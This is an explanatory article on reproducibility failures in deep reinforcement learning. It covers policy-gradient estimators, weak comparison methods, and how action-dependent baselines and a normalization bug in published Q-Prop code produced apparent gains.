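# Reproducibility failures in deep reinforcement learning: how code bugs and weak baselines produce apparent gains

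## Policy gradients, and how a new method is compared with an old one

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. Researchers have used it to play Atari games from the screen image, master Go, make simulated robots walk and, more recently, train language models. Most papers in the field propose a new method and report that it scores higher than an older one on a standard set of tasks. From 2017 on, other researchers reran many of these comparisons and found that part or all of the gain came from a bug, a choice in the code that the paper did not describe, a badly run older method, or luck. In an early example, Henderson, Islam and colleagues noted in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) that published scores for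 the same older algorithms differed widely.

### States, actions and returns

The learning program is called the agent, and everything it acts on is called the environment. At each time step the agent observes a state $s$, takes an action $a$ and receives a numerical reward $r$, and the environment moves to a new state. For a simulated walking robot, the state consists of positions and velocities, the action is a set of torques at the joints, and the reward is mostly forward speed. An episode runs from a starting state to some end, such as a fall or a time limit. The policy $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Here the policy is a neural network with adjustable parameters $\theta$.

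The return from time $t$ is the sum $r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value function $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the agent follows its current policy. $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from $s$ when the agent takes action $a$ first and then follows the policy. The advantage, $A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$, measures how much better $a$ is than the policy's average action in that state.

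### The policy-gradient estimator

Policy-gradient methods estimate the direction in which to change $\theta$ so that the expected return rises. For one sampled state and action, the estimator has the form

$$\hat g=\hat A(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s),$$

and the program averages it over a batch of samples. The factor $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ points in the direction that makes action $a$ more likely in state $s$. The weight $\hat A$ is an estimate, from the rewards that followed, of how good the action was. The crudest usable weight is the sampled return itself. It gives the right direction on average, so the estimate has no bias, but it scatters widely from sample to sample, because the return also depends on every later action and on chance events in the environment.

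A standard remedy is to subtract from the return some quantity $b(s)$ that depends on the state alone. This leaves the expectation of the estimator unchanged, since for any state

$$\mathbb{E}_a\big[b(s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]=b(s)\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}$$

$$=b(s)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

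The probabilities of all actions add up to 1 whatever $\theta$ is, so their sum has no gradient. (For continuous actions an integral takes the place of the sum.)

For example, suppose that in some state the agent picks one of two actions with equal probability, that the returns are 101 and 99, and that the factor $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ is +0.5 for the better action and −0.5 for the worse. Without the subtraction, the two possible estimates are 50.5 and −49.5. Their average, 0.5, is correct, but each estimate is far from it. If the program first subtracts 100 from each return, both estimates are exactly 0.5.

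The baseline $b(s)$ is usually a learned approximation of the value function, which turns the weight into an estimate of the advantage. The proof works only because $b(s)$ does not depend on the action and can therefore move outside the sum over actions. A method that subtracts an action-dependent baseline must add a correction term to stay unbiased. Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) re-examined several such methods in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* and traced their reported gains to other causes.

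### GAE, TRPO and PPO

Three techniques recur in the cases. The first, generalized advantage estimation (GAE), is a way of computing $\hat A$ that Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, developed from an earlier formula. It starts from the one-step error of the learned value function $\hat V$,

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat V(s_t),\qquad \hat A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{\infty}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}.$$

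With $\lambda=0$ only $\delta_t$ remains. Its variance is low, but any error in $\hat V$ biases the gradient. With $\lambda=1$ the intermediate value estimates cancel, leaving the sampled return minus $\hat V(s_t)$. This adds no bias however poor $\hat V$ is, but its variance is high. Intermediate settings trade bias against variance. In the paper's experiments on balancing a pole on a cart, $\lambda$ between 0.92 and 0.99 gave the best results.

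Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) limits the size of each update because the samples come from the old policy and give reliable estimates only for policies close to it. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) maximizes the average of $\rho\,\hat A$, where $\hat A$ is the estimated advantage and $\rho=\pi_\theta(a\mid s)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)$ is the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. The maximization is subject to a cap on the average KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the two policies. The paper proves that a related procedure, which penalizes the largest divergence in any state, never lowers the expected return. That penalty forced very small steps, so the practical algorithm caps the average divergence instead, and the proof does not strictly cover it. *Group Adaptive Clipping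 Policy Optimization* (2026) builds a training method for language models on the same guarantee.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) aims at a similar restraint with simpler mathematics. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, maximize the average of

$$\min\big(\rho\,\hat A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\big),$$

typically with $\epsilon=0.2$. If an action had a positive advantage, the objective stops rising once the new policy makes that action 1.2 times as probable as before. If the advantage was negative, there is nothing more to gain from pushing the ratio below 0.8. Ordinary gradient ascent can handle this objective, and the program can make several passes over the same batch of samples.

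### The test beds

Most comparisons use tasks from two families. In one, the agent controls a jointed body, such as Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Swimmer or Humanoid, in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Researchers favour these tasks as benchmarks because the bodies have many moving parts and need precise control. They long ran the tasks through the software library OpenAI Gym. Its maintained successor, Gymnasium (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), includes eleven MuJoCo environments.

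A policy can collect a substantial return without learning to move as intended. In Hopper, a policy earns a bonus for every step on which the body has not fallen, so staying upright for the full thousand steps yields a return of roughly 1,000. In Swimmer, Henderson and colleagues found that a body that curls up and flails without really swimming reaches about 130, while the best of the four algorithms they tested averaged 214.

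The other family consists of Atari 2600 video games. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) introduced an interface for programs to play them, and about 60 games became the standard suite. The agent generally sees only the screen, and its result is the game score, the undiscounted sum of rewards in an episode. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) count it as a strength that the games came from independent developers with no stake in any algorithm. They also found that researchers ran the benchmark under different rules. Some ended a training episode when the player lost a life, others only when the game was over. Some chose their settings on a few games and tested on the rest, while others tuned on the whole suite or game by game. Researchers often compared scores despite these differences. Training length also varies, from the usual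 200 million steps down to short versions such as Atari 100k.

### A typical experiment

The PPO paper is a typical example. To choose among versions of their objective, Schulman and colleagues trained agents with each one on seven MuJoCo tasks for a million time steps, with three random seeds per task. A random seed is a number that fixes a run's random choices, so changing it changes the network's starting parameters, the actions the agent tries, and therefore the data it learns from. They scored each run by its average reward over the last 100 episodes, rescaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1, and averaged them over each version's 21 runs. Clipping with $\epsilon=0.2$ scored highest, at 0.82, and the best version with a KL penalty scored 0.74.

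"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" compared PPO with older methods using learning curves, which plot an agent's reward against the amount of training. It also counted wins on 49 Atari games, averaging three runs per game. PPO won 30 games and ACER, an older algorithm, won 18 when the measure was average reward over all of training, which favors fast learning. In the same runs, ACER won 28 games and PPO won 19 when the measure was average reward over the last 100 episodes, which favors final skill.

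Papers in this literature use few random seeds. The TRPO paper reports averages over five runs for its robot tasks and a single run for each Atari game, and it states that results varied substantially from run to run. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer.

### Two meanings of "baseline"

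The word "baseline" is confusing because the field uses it for two unrelated things. Tucker and colleagues use it for the term $b$ that a program subtracts inside the gradient estimate. In the PPO paper, it means a method that other methods are compared with. The paper includes the KL-penalty version, for example, because it is "an important baseline". A widely used collection of reference code is also named OpenAI Baselines. From here on, "baseline function" means the subtracted term, and "comparison method" means the older method that a new one is compared with. In a weak comparison, the comparison method scores lower than it could.

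### Four parts of a reported gain

In an invented example, a paper reports that a new method scores 3,400 on a robot task and an older one scores 2,600, a gain of 800. A reader sees only those two numbers, but someone with unlimited computing power could find the four in between.

| What someone runs | Score |
|---|---|
| New method, as published (a few seeds) | 3,400 |
| New method, average over very many seeds | 3,300 |
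| New program with only the new idea taken out, many seeds | 3,250 |
| Old method, correctly coded and well tuned, many seeds | 2,950 |
| Old method as the authors ran it, many seeds | 2,700 |
| Old method, as published (a few seeds) | 2,600 |

The gain of 800 now splits into four parts:

- The idea itself adds 50, the drop from 3,300 to 3,250 when someone removes it and changes nothing else.
- Other differences between the two programs add 300 (3,250 against 2,950).
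- The shortfall of the comparison method adds 250, because the authors' version of it averages 2,700 and could have averaged 2,950.
- Chance adds 200: the published runs of the new method came out 100 too high and those of the old one 100 too low.

Each part calls for its own experiment. An ablation, which removes or adds one component at a time, measures the effect of the new idea. Tuning and debugging the old method shows how far it fell short of what it could do, and running more seeds reduces the part due to chance. Differences in code are harder to find because they can look trivial. Towers and colleagues give the example of how a program handles the end of an episode. If the episode ends because the robot has fallen, no more reward can follow, so the value after the last step is zero. If it ends only because time ran out, the program should use the estimated value of the last state.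 OpenAI Gym did not clearly separate the two cases, so two programs for the same algorithm could treat them differently.

If the idea and the code details interact, the split between them depends on the order of the experiments. Adding the idea to the plain old program might raise the score by 200, from 2,950 to 3,150, and the other details would then account for only 150 of the way to 3,300. Testing every combination removes the ambiguity. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) did this for PPO and TRPO in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, running each with and without a set of code details. The split also depends on how one classifies a helpful trick that appears only in the new program. One can call it a code difference or blame the authors for withholding it from the old method. The table counts it as a code difference and reserves "shortfall" for bugs, poor tuning and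 poor evaluation of the old method.

### Three ways for a gain to mislead

A paper can report a real gain but credit it to the wrong cause. In the example, the new program scores 350 points higher than a well-run old one, but 300 of those points come from details that the paper doesn't highlight. Someone who downloads the program gets the full gain, while a researcher who builds on only the idea gets 50 points.

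An apparent gain can exist only because the comparison was weak. The 250-point shortfall disappears once somebody runs the old method properly. This can happen without anyone cheating. Henderson and colleagues observed that researchers often write their own versions of the methods they compare against. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, found that the way researchers tune hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, chosen before training) still varied widely between papers. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a "designer's curse", in which people spend months on their own algorithm and far less on its rivals. They also point out that one good setting is enough to show that a new method can solve a problem, whereas showing that the old one fails means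 ruling out every reasonable setting. In their demonstration, a made-up "new" algorithm seemed far better than DQN, a well-known older method, on a task called Lunar Lander. The DQN code still had settings tuned for another environment, and retuning it improved its performance so much that the claim no longer held.

The 200 points due to chance would, on average, disappear in a rerun with fresh seeds. Chance can raise or lower a score, so its effects should cancel out across many papers unless authors choose which runs to show. Henderson and colleagues found that reporting only the best few of several trials was not uncommon.

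## Action-dependent baselines: the promised gain and how much variance there was to remove

A baseline function that depends only on the state cannot cancel differences between actions, so between 2016 and 2018 four research groups let the baseline depend on both state and action. They reported gains in learning speed ranging from about 10% to tenfold, which they attributed to lower variance. Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues then asked how much variance such a baseline could remove.

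### The estimator and its correction term

When $b$ depends on the action, its average contribution to the gradient estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}_a\big[b(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]=\sum_a b(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_a\big[b(s,a)\big],$$

where the derivative acts on the policy and treats $b$ as fixed. This is generally not zero, so a program that subtracts $b(s,a)$ must add the same amount back:

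$$\hat g=\big(\hat A(s,a,\tau)-b(s,a)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)+\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_a\big[b(s,a)\big].$$

Here $\tau$ is everything that happens after the action, and $\hat A$ is either the plain return or a more refined estimate such as GAE. Statisticians call the technique a control variate. They subtract a quantity correlated with the noisy one, then add back the known mean of the quantity they subtracted.

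The earlier example with two equally likely actions shows why the correction is needed. The returns were 101 and 99, the factors $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ were +0.5 and −0.5, and the correct gradient was 0.5. If $b(s,a)$ equals the exact return of each action, the first term is zero whichever action the agent picks, so on its own it would never change the policy. The correction term weights each return by the action's probability times its factor and adds the results, which gives the whole gradient, $0.25\times101-0.25\times99=0.5$, with no variance.

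The correction depends only on the policy and on $b$, both of which are known, so a program can compute it without any further steps in the environment. With a few discrete actions, the program sums over them. With continuous actions, such as joint torques, the average of a neural network over all possible actions usually has no exact formula, and the four designs differ mainly in how they handle this.

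### Four designs

Gu, Lillicrap and colleagues (2016), in *Q-Prop*, started from a critic, a neural network $Q_w(s,a)$ that approximates $Q(s,a)$. The critic can learn from stored data that earlier policies collected, which an ordinary policy gradient has to throw away. They replaced the critic by its first-order Taylor expansion, a straight-line approximation around the policy's mean action $\mu_\theta(s)$:

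$$b(s,a)=\nabla_a Q_w(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s)}\cdot\big(a-\mu_\theta(s)\big).$$

The average of a linear function depends only on the mean action, so the correction is exactly the slope of the critic times $\nabla_\theta\mu_\theta(s)$. However, $b$ doesn't capture any of the critic's curvature. The preferred version, "conservative" Q-Prop, switches the baseline off wherever a one-sample estimate suggests that it moves in the opposite direction to the advantage.

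Liu, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *Action-Dependent Control Variates for Policy Optimization via Stein's Identity*, removed the restriction to straight lines. Most policies for robot tasks are Gaussian, so one can write the action as $a=\mu_\theta(s)+\sigma_\theta(s)\,\xi$, where $\xi$ is random noise that does not depend on $\theta$. With the noise held fixed, a small change in $\theta$ shifts the action by a known amount, and

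$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_a\big[b(s,a)\big]=\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[\nabla_\theta a\;\nabla_a b(s,a)\big].$$

A program can estimate the right-hand side from sampled actions, usually with low variance, for any smooth $b$, including a neural network. Liu and colleagues derived the equation from Stein's identity, a general result about probability distributions, and showed that Q-Prop is the special case in which $b$ is linear in the action. They fitted $b$ either to the observed returns or by minimizing the variance of the gradient estimate.

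Grathwohl, Choi and colleagues (2017) independently developed a similar estimator, LAX, in *Backpropagation through the Void*. They trained $b$ only to reduce variance. Because $b$ does not affect the mean of $\hat g$, any change to $b$ that lowers the average of $\hat g^2$ lowers the variance by the same amount, and a single sample gives an unbiased estimate of the direction in which to adjust $b$. A companion estimator, RELAX, handles discrete actions using a continuous stand-in.

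Wu, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2018), in *Variance Reduction for Policy Gradient with Action-Dependent Factorized Baselines*, avoided the correction term altogether. A typical robot policy draws the torque at each joint independently once the state is given, so $\log\pi_\theta$ is a sum with one term per action dimension. For dimension $i$ they subtracted a separate function $b_i(s,a^{-i})$, where $a^{-i}$ means all the other dimensions:

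$$\hat g=\sum_i\big(\hat A-b_i(s,a^{-i})\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^i\mid s).$$

Since $b_i$ does not depend on $a^i$, the proof for state-only functions applies to each term separately. The version that needs the least computation sets $b_i$ to a learned approximation of $Q$, with $a^i$ replaced by its average value. This removes noise from the other joints but not the effect of joint $i$ on its own term.

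### What the papers reported

The table lists some of the main comparisons. LAX and RELAX are compared with A2C, a standard policy-gradient method that uses a learned value function as its baseline.

| Method | Task and measure | New method | Comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-Prop | Humanoid, episodes to reach a return of 2,500 | 14,750 | not within 30,000 (TRPO) |
| Q-Prop | Walker2d, episodes to reach a return of 3,000 | 3,685 | 18,875 (TRPO) |
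| Stein control variates | Humanoid, average reward after 10 million steps | 3,847 | 2,207 (PPO) |
| RELAX | Cart-pole, episodes to solve | 472 | 1,152 (A2C) |
| RELAX | Lunar Lander, episodes to solve | 68,712 | 162,374 (A2C) |
| LAX | Inverted pendulum, episodes to solve | 2,067 | 6,243 (A2C) |
| Factorized | Target matching, 2,000 dimensions, iterations to solve | 595.5 | 671.5 (state-only function) |

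Gu and colleagues' most striking claim was that conservative Q-Prop reached an average reward of 4,000 on HalfCheetah with about a tenth of the samples that TRPO needed. The size of that lead depends on the reward threshold. Their summary across tasks used a threshold of 4,700 for HalfCheetah, which Q-Prop crossed after 20,785 episodes and TRPO after 26,370. Q-Prop was faster on six of the seven tasks in that summary, and TRPO was slightly faster on Hopper.

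Liu and colleagues tested three forms of baseline function with two fitting methods on two humanoid tasks, averaging three seeds each time. Eleven of the twelve combinations scored higher than PPO with an ordinary value function. The exception scored 117,962 on HumanoidStandup, where PPO with the value function scored 128,765. Liu and colleagues also measured the gradient variance for a fixed Walker2d policy and found it far lower with their functions. According to Tucker and colleagues, some of the reductions they reported were six orders of magnitude.

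The LAX and RELAX results are averages over five seeds, and Grathwohl and colleagues chose the settings that solved each task fastest. For the inverted pendulum, they describe search grids with 24 combinations of settings for LAX and nine for A2C. A larger search gives a method more chances of a lucky result, but luck alone is unlikely to explain a threefold difference.

The gains from factorized functions were smaller. In Wu and colleagues' target-matching task, the agent takes one action, a list of $m$ numbers, and loses reward in proportion to its squared distance from a fixed target. With 12 dimensions, the two methods took the same number of iterations. With 100, 400 and 2,000 dimensions, the factorized function saved 9% to 12% of the iterations. Wu and colleagues also showed learning curves in which their method did better on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant. These robots have only three,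 six and eight action dimensions, so a large number of dimensions cannot explain the improvement.

### Splitting the variance into three parts

Tucker and colleagues used the law of total variance to work out which part of the variance of $\hat g$ these functions can affect. Under this law, when samples are sorted into groups, the total variance equals the average variance within the groups plus the variance of the group averages.

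Sorting first by state gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat g)=\mathbb{E}_s\big[\operatorname{Var}_{a,\tau\mid s}(\hat g)\big]+\operatorname{Var}_s\big(\mathbb{E}_{a,\tau\mid s}[\hat g]\big).$$

The baseline function does not affect the last term, because in every state the subtraction and the correction cancel on average. The correction also does not affect the variance within a state, because it is constant once the state is fixed.

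The next step sorts the samples from one state by action. Write $z$ for $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ and $\bar A(s,a)$ for the average of $\hat A$ over all the ways in which the episode might continue. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}_{a,\tau\mid s}(\hat g)=\mathbb{E}_{a\mid s}\big[\operatorname{Var}_{\tau\mid s,a}(\hat A\,z)\big]+\operatorname{Var}_{a\mid s}\big((\bar A-b)\,z\big).$$

With both state and action fixed, $b(s,a)$ is a constant too, so it disappears from the first term on the right. Putting the pieces together gives

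$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat g)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{s,a}\big[\operatorname{Var}_{\tau\mid s,a}(\hat A\,z)\big]}_{\text{trajectory part}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_s\big[\operatorname{Var}_{a\mid s}\big((\bar A-b)\,z\big)\big]}_{\text{action part}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_s\big(\mathbb{E}_{a\mid s}[\bar A\,z]\big)}_{\text{state part}}.$$

Each part corresponds to something the agent samples only sparsely. The agent visits a limited number of states, tries one action in each, and follows one continuation from there. The baseline appears only in the action part. Choosing $b(s,a)=\bar A(s,a)$ makes that part zero, and when $\hat A$ is the plain return, $\bar A$ is $Q(s,a)$.

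A state-only baseline often removes most of the part of the variance that comes from actions. An action-dependent baseline can further remove at most what remains of that part. Whether this matters depends on how large the remainder is compared with the parts that come from trajectories and states.

### A perfect baseline function that hardly helps

In an invented task with a single state, the state part is zero. The agent pushes left, does nothing or pushes right, each with probability one third. The policy has one parameter, and $z$ is −1, 0 and +1 for the three actions, respectively. Their expected returns are 97, 100 and 103. Later actions and chance events make the actual return vary around these values with a standard deviation of 12, or a variance of 144.

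The trajectory part is 144 times the average of $z^2$. Since $z^2$ is 1 for two of the three actions, this comes to 96 for any baseline function.

Without a baseline, the average estimates for the three actions are −97, 0 and 103. Their mean is 2, the correct gradient, and their variance is about 6,669. Using the state's value, 100, as the baseline changes them to 3, 0 and 3. The mean is still 2, but the variance falls to 2. A perfect action-dependent baseline removes the remaining variance.

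| Baseline function | Action part | Trajectory part | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,669 | 96 | 6,765 |
| Value of the state | 2 | 96 | 98 |
| Exact expected return of each action | 0 | 96 | 96 |

The value function cuts the variance by more than 98%. Replacing it with a perfect action-dependent function would save another 2%, so the agent could reach the same accuracy with 96 samples instead of 98. A learned function would be imperfect, and its errors could easily erase that gain.

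The saving is much larger when later events hardly matter. With a standard deviation of 1 instead of 12, the trajectory part falls to about 0.67, and the perfect function cuts the total by three quarters, from 2.67 to 0.67.

### Measurements on a point mass and two simulated robots

Tucker and colleagues first measured the three parts in a task simple enough for nearly exact calculation. Over 100 steps, a point mass has to reach the center of a plane and stay there. The physics is linear, the costs are quadratic and all the noise is Gaussian, so $Q$, $V$ and the true gradient have closed-form expressions. The researchers repeated the measurement at several stages of training.

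With plain returns and no baseline, the action part of the variance was much larger than the other two parts. Subtracting the exact value function removed most of the action part. The remainder was much smaller than the trajectory part, so a perfect action-dependent baseline would have made little difference to the total variance, as in the invented example.

They then turned to Humanoid and HalfCheetah and measured the parts while TRPO trained the policy. No closed formulas exist here, but a simulator can return to the same state and action as often as one likes. To estimate the trajectory part, the researchers drew two independent continuations from the same state and action. With $x$ and $x'$ for the two resulting values of $\hat A$, they averaged

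$$(x^2-x\,x')\,z^2.$$

The first product estimates the mean of the square, and the second estimates the square of the mean, so their difference estimates the variance. For the action part of the variance, they also drew more actions in the same state. The state part was so small that they settled for an upper bound on it.

When $\hat A$ was the plain return, the trajectory part of the variance dominated on these robots too, so even a perfect action-dependent baseline would not have improved noticeably on a perfect state-only one.

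GAE removed much of the trajectory noise, so the action part made up a larger share of the remaining variance, and a perfect action-dependent function would have lowered the total. This case is favorable to the four designs, and it is realistic because Q-Prop and the Stein control variates both used GAE in their experiments.

In a real training run, however, the baseline function must be learned from samples and is imperfect. When Tucker and colleagues trained neural networks as baselines, the state-only and action-dependent networks left about the same variance, much more than the perfect functions did. With GAE, the variance curves for both kinds of network were indistinguishable from the curve for no additional baseline function. The error in the learned functions was larger than the benefit that action dependence could have brought. According to their measurements, making the value function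 and the state-only function more accurate would have reduced the variance far more than replacing a perfect state-only function with a perfect action-dependent one.

These measurements cover two robots and one training algorithm, and Tucker and colleagues note that the sizes of the parts vary with the task, the policy and the networks, so they do not prove that action dependence is useless. But the earlier papers had reported gains on both Humanoid and HalfCheetah. Lower variance was therefore no longer a convincing explanation for those gains, and Tucker and colleagues found a better one in the published code.

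### When action dependence should pay

The decomposition also implies that an action-dependent baseline can succeed only if the action part left by a state-only function is large compared with the trajectory and state parts combined. Tucker and colleagues expected this in tasks where a single action can decide the outcome, such as walking along a cliff, where one wrong step brings a large loss. The three-action task above would resemble such a case if the expected returns were 0, 50 and 100 and the later scatter were unchanged. With the state's value as the baseline function, the action part would be about 556 and the total 652. A perfect action-dependent function would reduce the total to 96, a cut of 85%.

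The target-matching task of Wu and colleagues fully satisfies the condition. It has one state and one step, and the action alone determines the reward, so the trajectory and state parts of the variance are both zero. Yet training time fell by at most 12%. Reducing variance therefore does not guarantee proportionally faster learning, even when there is a lot of variance to remove.

*Off-OAB* (2024) found that a learned action-dependent baseline gave consistently lower variance than a state-only one on Hopper, Walker2d and Ant. Each variance estimate came from ten repeated gradient measurements. These gradient estimates used data from a different policy, whereas the measurements on Humanoid and HalfCheetah used fresh data from the current policy. The result shows that a learned baseline can reduce variance in some settings, but it doesn't overturn the finding for fresh data.

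*Trajectory-wise Control Variates for Variance Reduction in Policy Gradient Methods* (Cheng, Yan and Boots, 2019) targets the trajectory part instead. It uses the same three-way split and analyzes how the parts change as a Gaussian policy becomes less random. Without a baseline function, its upper bounds on the action and trajectory parts both grow as $h^2/\sigma^4$, where $h$ is the episode length and $\sigma$ sets the policy's randomness. Its bound on the state part grows only as $h^2$. Upper bounds do not determine the actual sizes, but these agree with the measured pattern that removing the action part completely can still leave a very noisy estimate.

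Their remedy exploits the fact that much of what happens after an action consists of more actions by the same policy. For each later step $t$, the program also subtracts

$$\hat Q(s_t,a_t)-\mathbb{E}_{a\mid s_t}\big[\hat Q(s_t,a)\big],$$

which measures how much better or worse than average the later action was. This difference has mean zero given everything that came before, so it adds no bias to the gradient for the earlier action. It cancels noise from the agent's later choices but not from chance events in the environment, and Cheng and colleagues accordingly found the method most effective when the environment is close to deterministic. The trajectory part is thus out of reach only for a baseline function that depends on nothing beyond the current state and action.

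In a fully deterministic environment, the later actions account for all of the trajectory noise. The return $G$ then splits exactly into

$$G=V(s_0)+\sum_{t}\gamma^t A(s_t,a_t),$$

because each advantage records how much one choice raised or lowered the expected return, and nothing else intervenes. *On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning and its Reduction* (2026) uses this split for estimates of the value function: subtracting the exact advantages removes their variance entirely. With random transitions, some noise remains, and canceling it requires a further term for which no easy method of estimation is known.

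Language models are a natural place to use this, because the current text and the chosen token, or word fragment, fully determine the next state. In *ABC*, Pan, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) trained models on mathematics problems, using a program to check the answers. For each token, they subtracted a learned value and the learned advantages of all the tokens from the return, then added a correction term for that token. The estimator is algebraically equivalent to the one from 2019. After 100 updates, its performance was competitive with Dr. GRPO, a current method that samples several answers to each question and compares their rewards.

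Pan and colleagues used only 100 updates, but they first trained the network that predicts values and advantages on about 8.2 million stored answers, roughly ten times as many as those updates used. That network had 8 billion parameters, while the models they were training had between 0.6 and 4 billion. They found that including advantages made the network's predictions of the return substantially more accurate. The learned functions on Humanoid and HalfCheetah had failed at this prediction step. The improvement was smaller for larger models, probably because their token choices are less random and so explain less of the variation in reward.

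A function that is perfect for one estimate may not be the best for a whole training update. The split by Tucker and colleagues describes the estimate from one state and one action, but an update adds up many such estimates, which all involve the same network parameters. *Variance-Optimal Control Variates for Learning with Black-box Feedback* (2026) proves that the exact $Q$ minimizes the variance of each term taken alone, but can be arbitrarily far from the best choice for the sum. The noise in different terms can be correlated, and choosing a function term by term ignores that correlation.

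Later writers have drawn different lessons from the original dispute. *Shrinking the Variance* (2025), a paper on training language models, concludes from the work of Tucker and colleagues that simple state-only functions can match or beat more complex ones if the value function is accurate. *Probabilistic Inference and Learning with Stein's Method* (2026) still credits the Stein control variates with substantially reducing variance and with the faster learning that the original paper attributed to them.

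## Action-dependent baselines: what the published code did

Lower variance did not seem to explain why Q-Prop and the Stein control variates had outperformed older methods on Humanoid and HalfCheetah. To find the cause, Tucker and colleagues read the code released with Q-Prop, the Stein control variates and LAX, and reran it with corrections. They left out Wu and colleagues' factorized functions because the code for those had not yet been published.

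The published code did not quite implement the methods the papers described. Some of the differences biased the gradient, and on some tasks the bias itself improved learning. Other experiments used a sound estimator but made an unfair comparison.

### Q-Prop and IPG: rescaling one term and not the other

Policy-gradient programs often normalize the weights $\hat A$ by subtracting the batch average and dividing by the batch standard deviation, which gives the weights a variance of 1. With an ordinary estimator, the division is harmless because it multiplies the whole gradient by one positive number, which changes the length of the step but not its direction. TRPO sets the length of each step from its cap on the KL divergence, so the division changes almost nothing there.

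Q-Prop's gradient has two terms. One multiplies the learning signal, $\hat A-b$, by $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, and the other is the correction that restores what the subtraction took away. The released code normalized the learning signal and left the correction as it was:

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{\hat\sigma}\big(\hat A-b(s,a)-\hat\mu\big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)+\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_a\big[b(s,a)\big],$$

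where $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the learning signal in the batch. The pseudocode that Gu and colleagues printed for Q-Prop centers the signal but contains no division.

The effect on the average gradient takes only a few lines to derive. Let $g$ be the gradient that the estimator should produce, and let $g_b$ be the gradient of the baseline function's expected value, averaged over states. In a large batch, $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ are nearly constant, so one can treat them as fixed numbers $\mu$ and $\sigma$. The constant $\mu$ does not depend on the action and drops out on average. The average of $b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ is $g_b$, which is why the estimator needs a correction in the first place. Therefore

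$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g]=\frac{g-g_b}{\sigma}+g_b=\frac{g}{\sigma}+\Big(1-\frac{1}{\sigma}\Big)g_b.$$

If $\sigma$ equals 1, the result is $g$. Otherwise, the program follows a mixture of the correct gradient and the gradient of its learned baseline function, which may be wrong.

In an invented example, a policy has two parameters, each setting the average torque at one joint. More torque at joint 1 raises the expected return at a rate of 10, while torque at joint 2 has no effect, so $g=(10,0)$. The learned function is correct for joint 1 but assigns the same effect to joint 2, so $g_b=(10,10)$.

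| $\sigma$ | $g/\sigma$ | $(1-1/\sigma)\,g_b$ | Average update | Angle from the correct direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (20, 0) | (−10, −10) | (10, −10) | 45° |
| 1 | (10, 0) | (0, 0) | (10, 0) | 0° |
| 2 | (5, 0) | (5, 5) | (10, 5) | 27° |
| 10 | (1, 0) | (9, 9) | (10, 9) | 42° |

With $\sigma=10$, the code changes the useless torque almost as much as the useful one. With $\sigma=0.5$, it overcorrects and lowers the useless torque. If the code divided both terms by $\sigma$, every row would point in the direction (1, 0).

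The direction also depends on the units of the reward. Suppose $\sigma$ is 10. Dividing all rewards by 10 doesn't change the task, but $g$ becomes (1, 0), $g_b$ becomes (1, 1), $\sigma$ becomes 1, and the average update is correct.

When $\sigma$ is greater than 1, the error buys a large reduction in variance. In an appendix, Tucker and colleagues analyze an estimator that multiplies the learning-signal term by a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and keeps the correction at full strength. (This $\lambda$ has nothing to do with the one in GAE.) Up to an overall sign, its bias is

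$$(1-\lambda)\,(g_b-g),$$

which is small if the baseline function is accurate. The variance within each state falls by the factor $\lambda^2$. With $\sigma=10$, $\lambda$ is 0.1 and this variance falls to a hundredth. The reduction includes the trajectory part, which an unbiased action-dependent function cannot touch. The faulty code therefore did reduce noise where the published method could not, at the price of sometimes pointing the wrong way.

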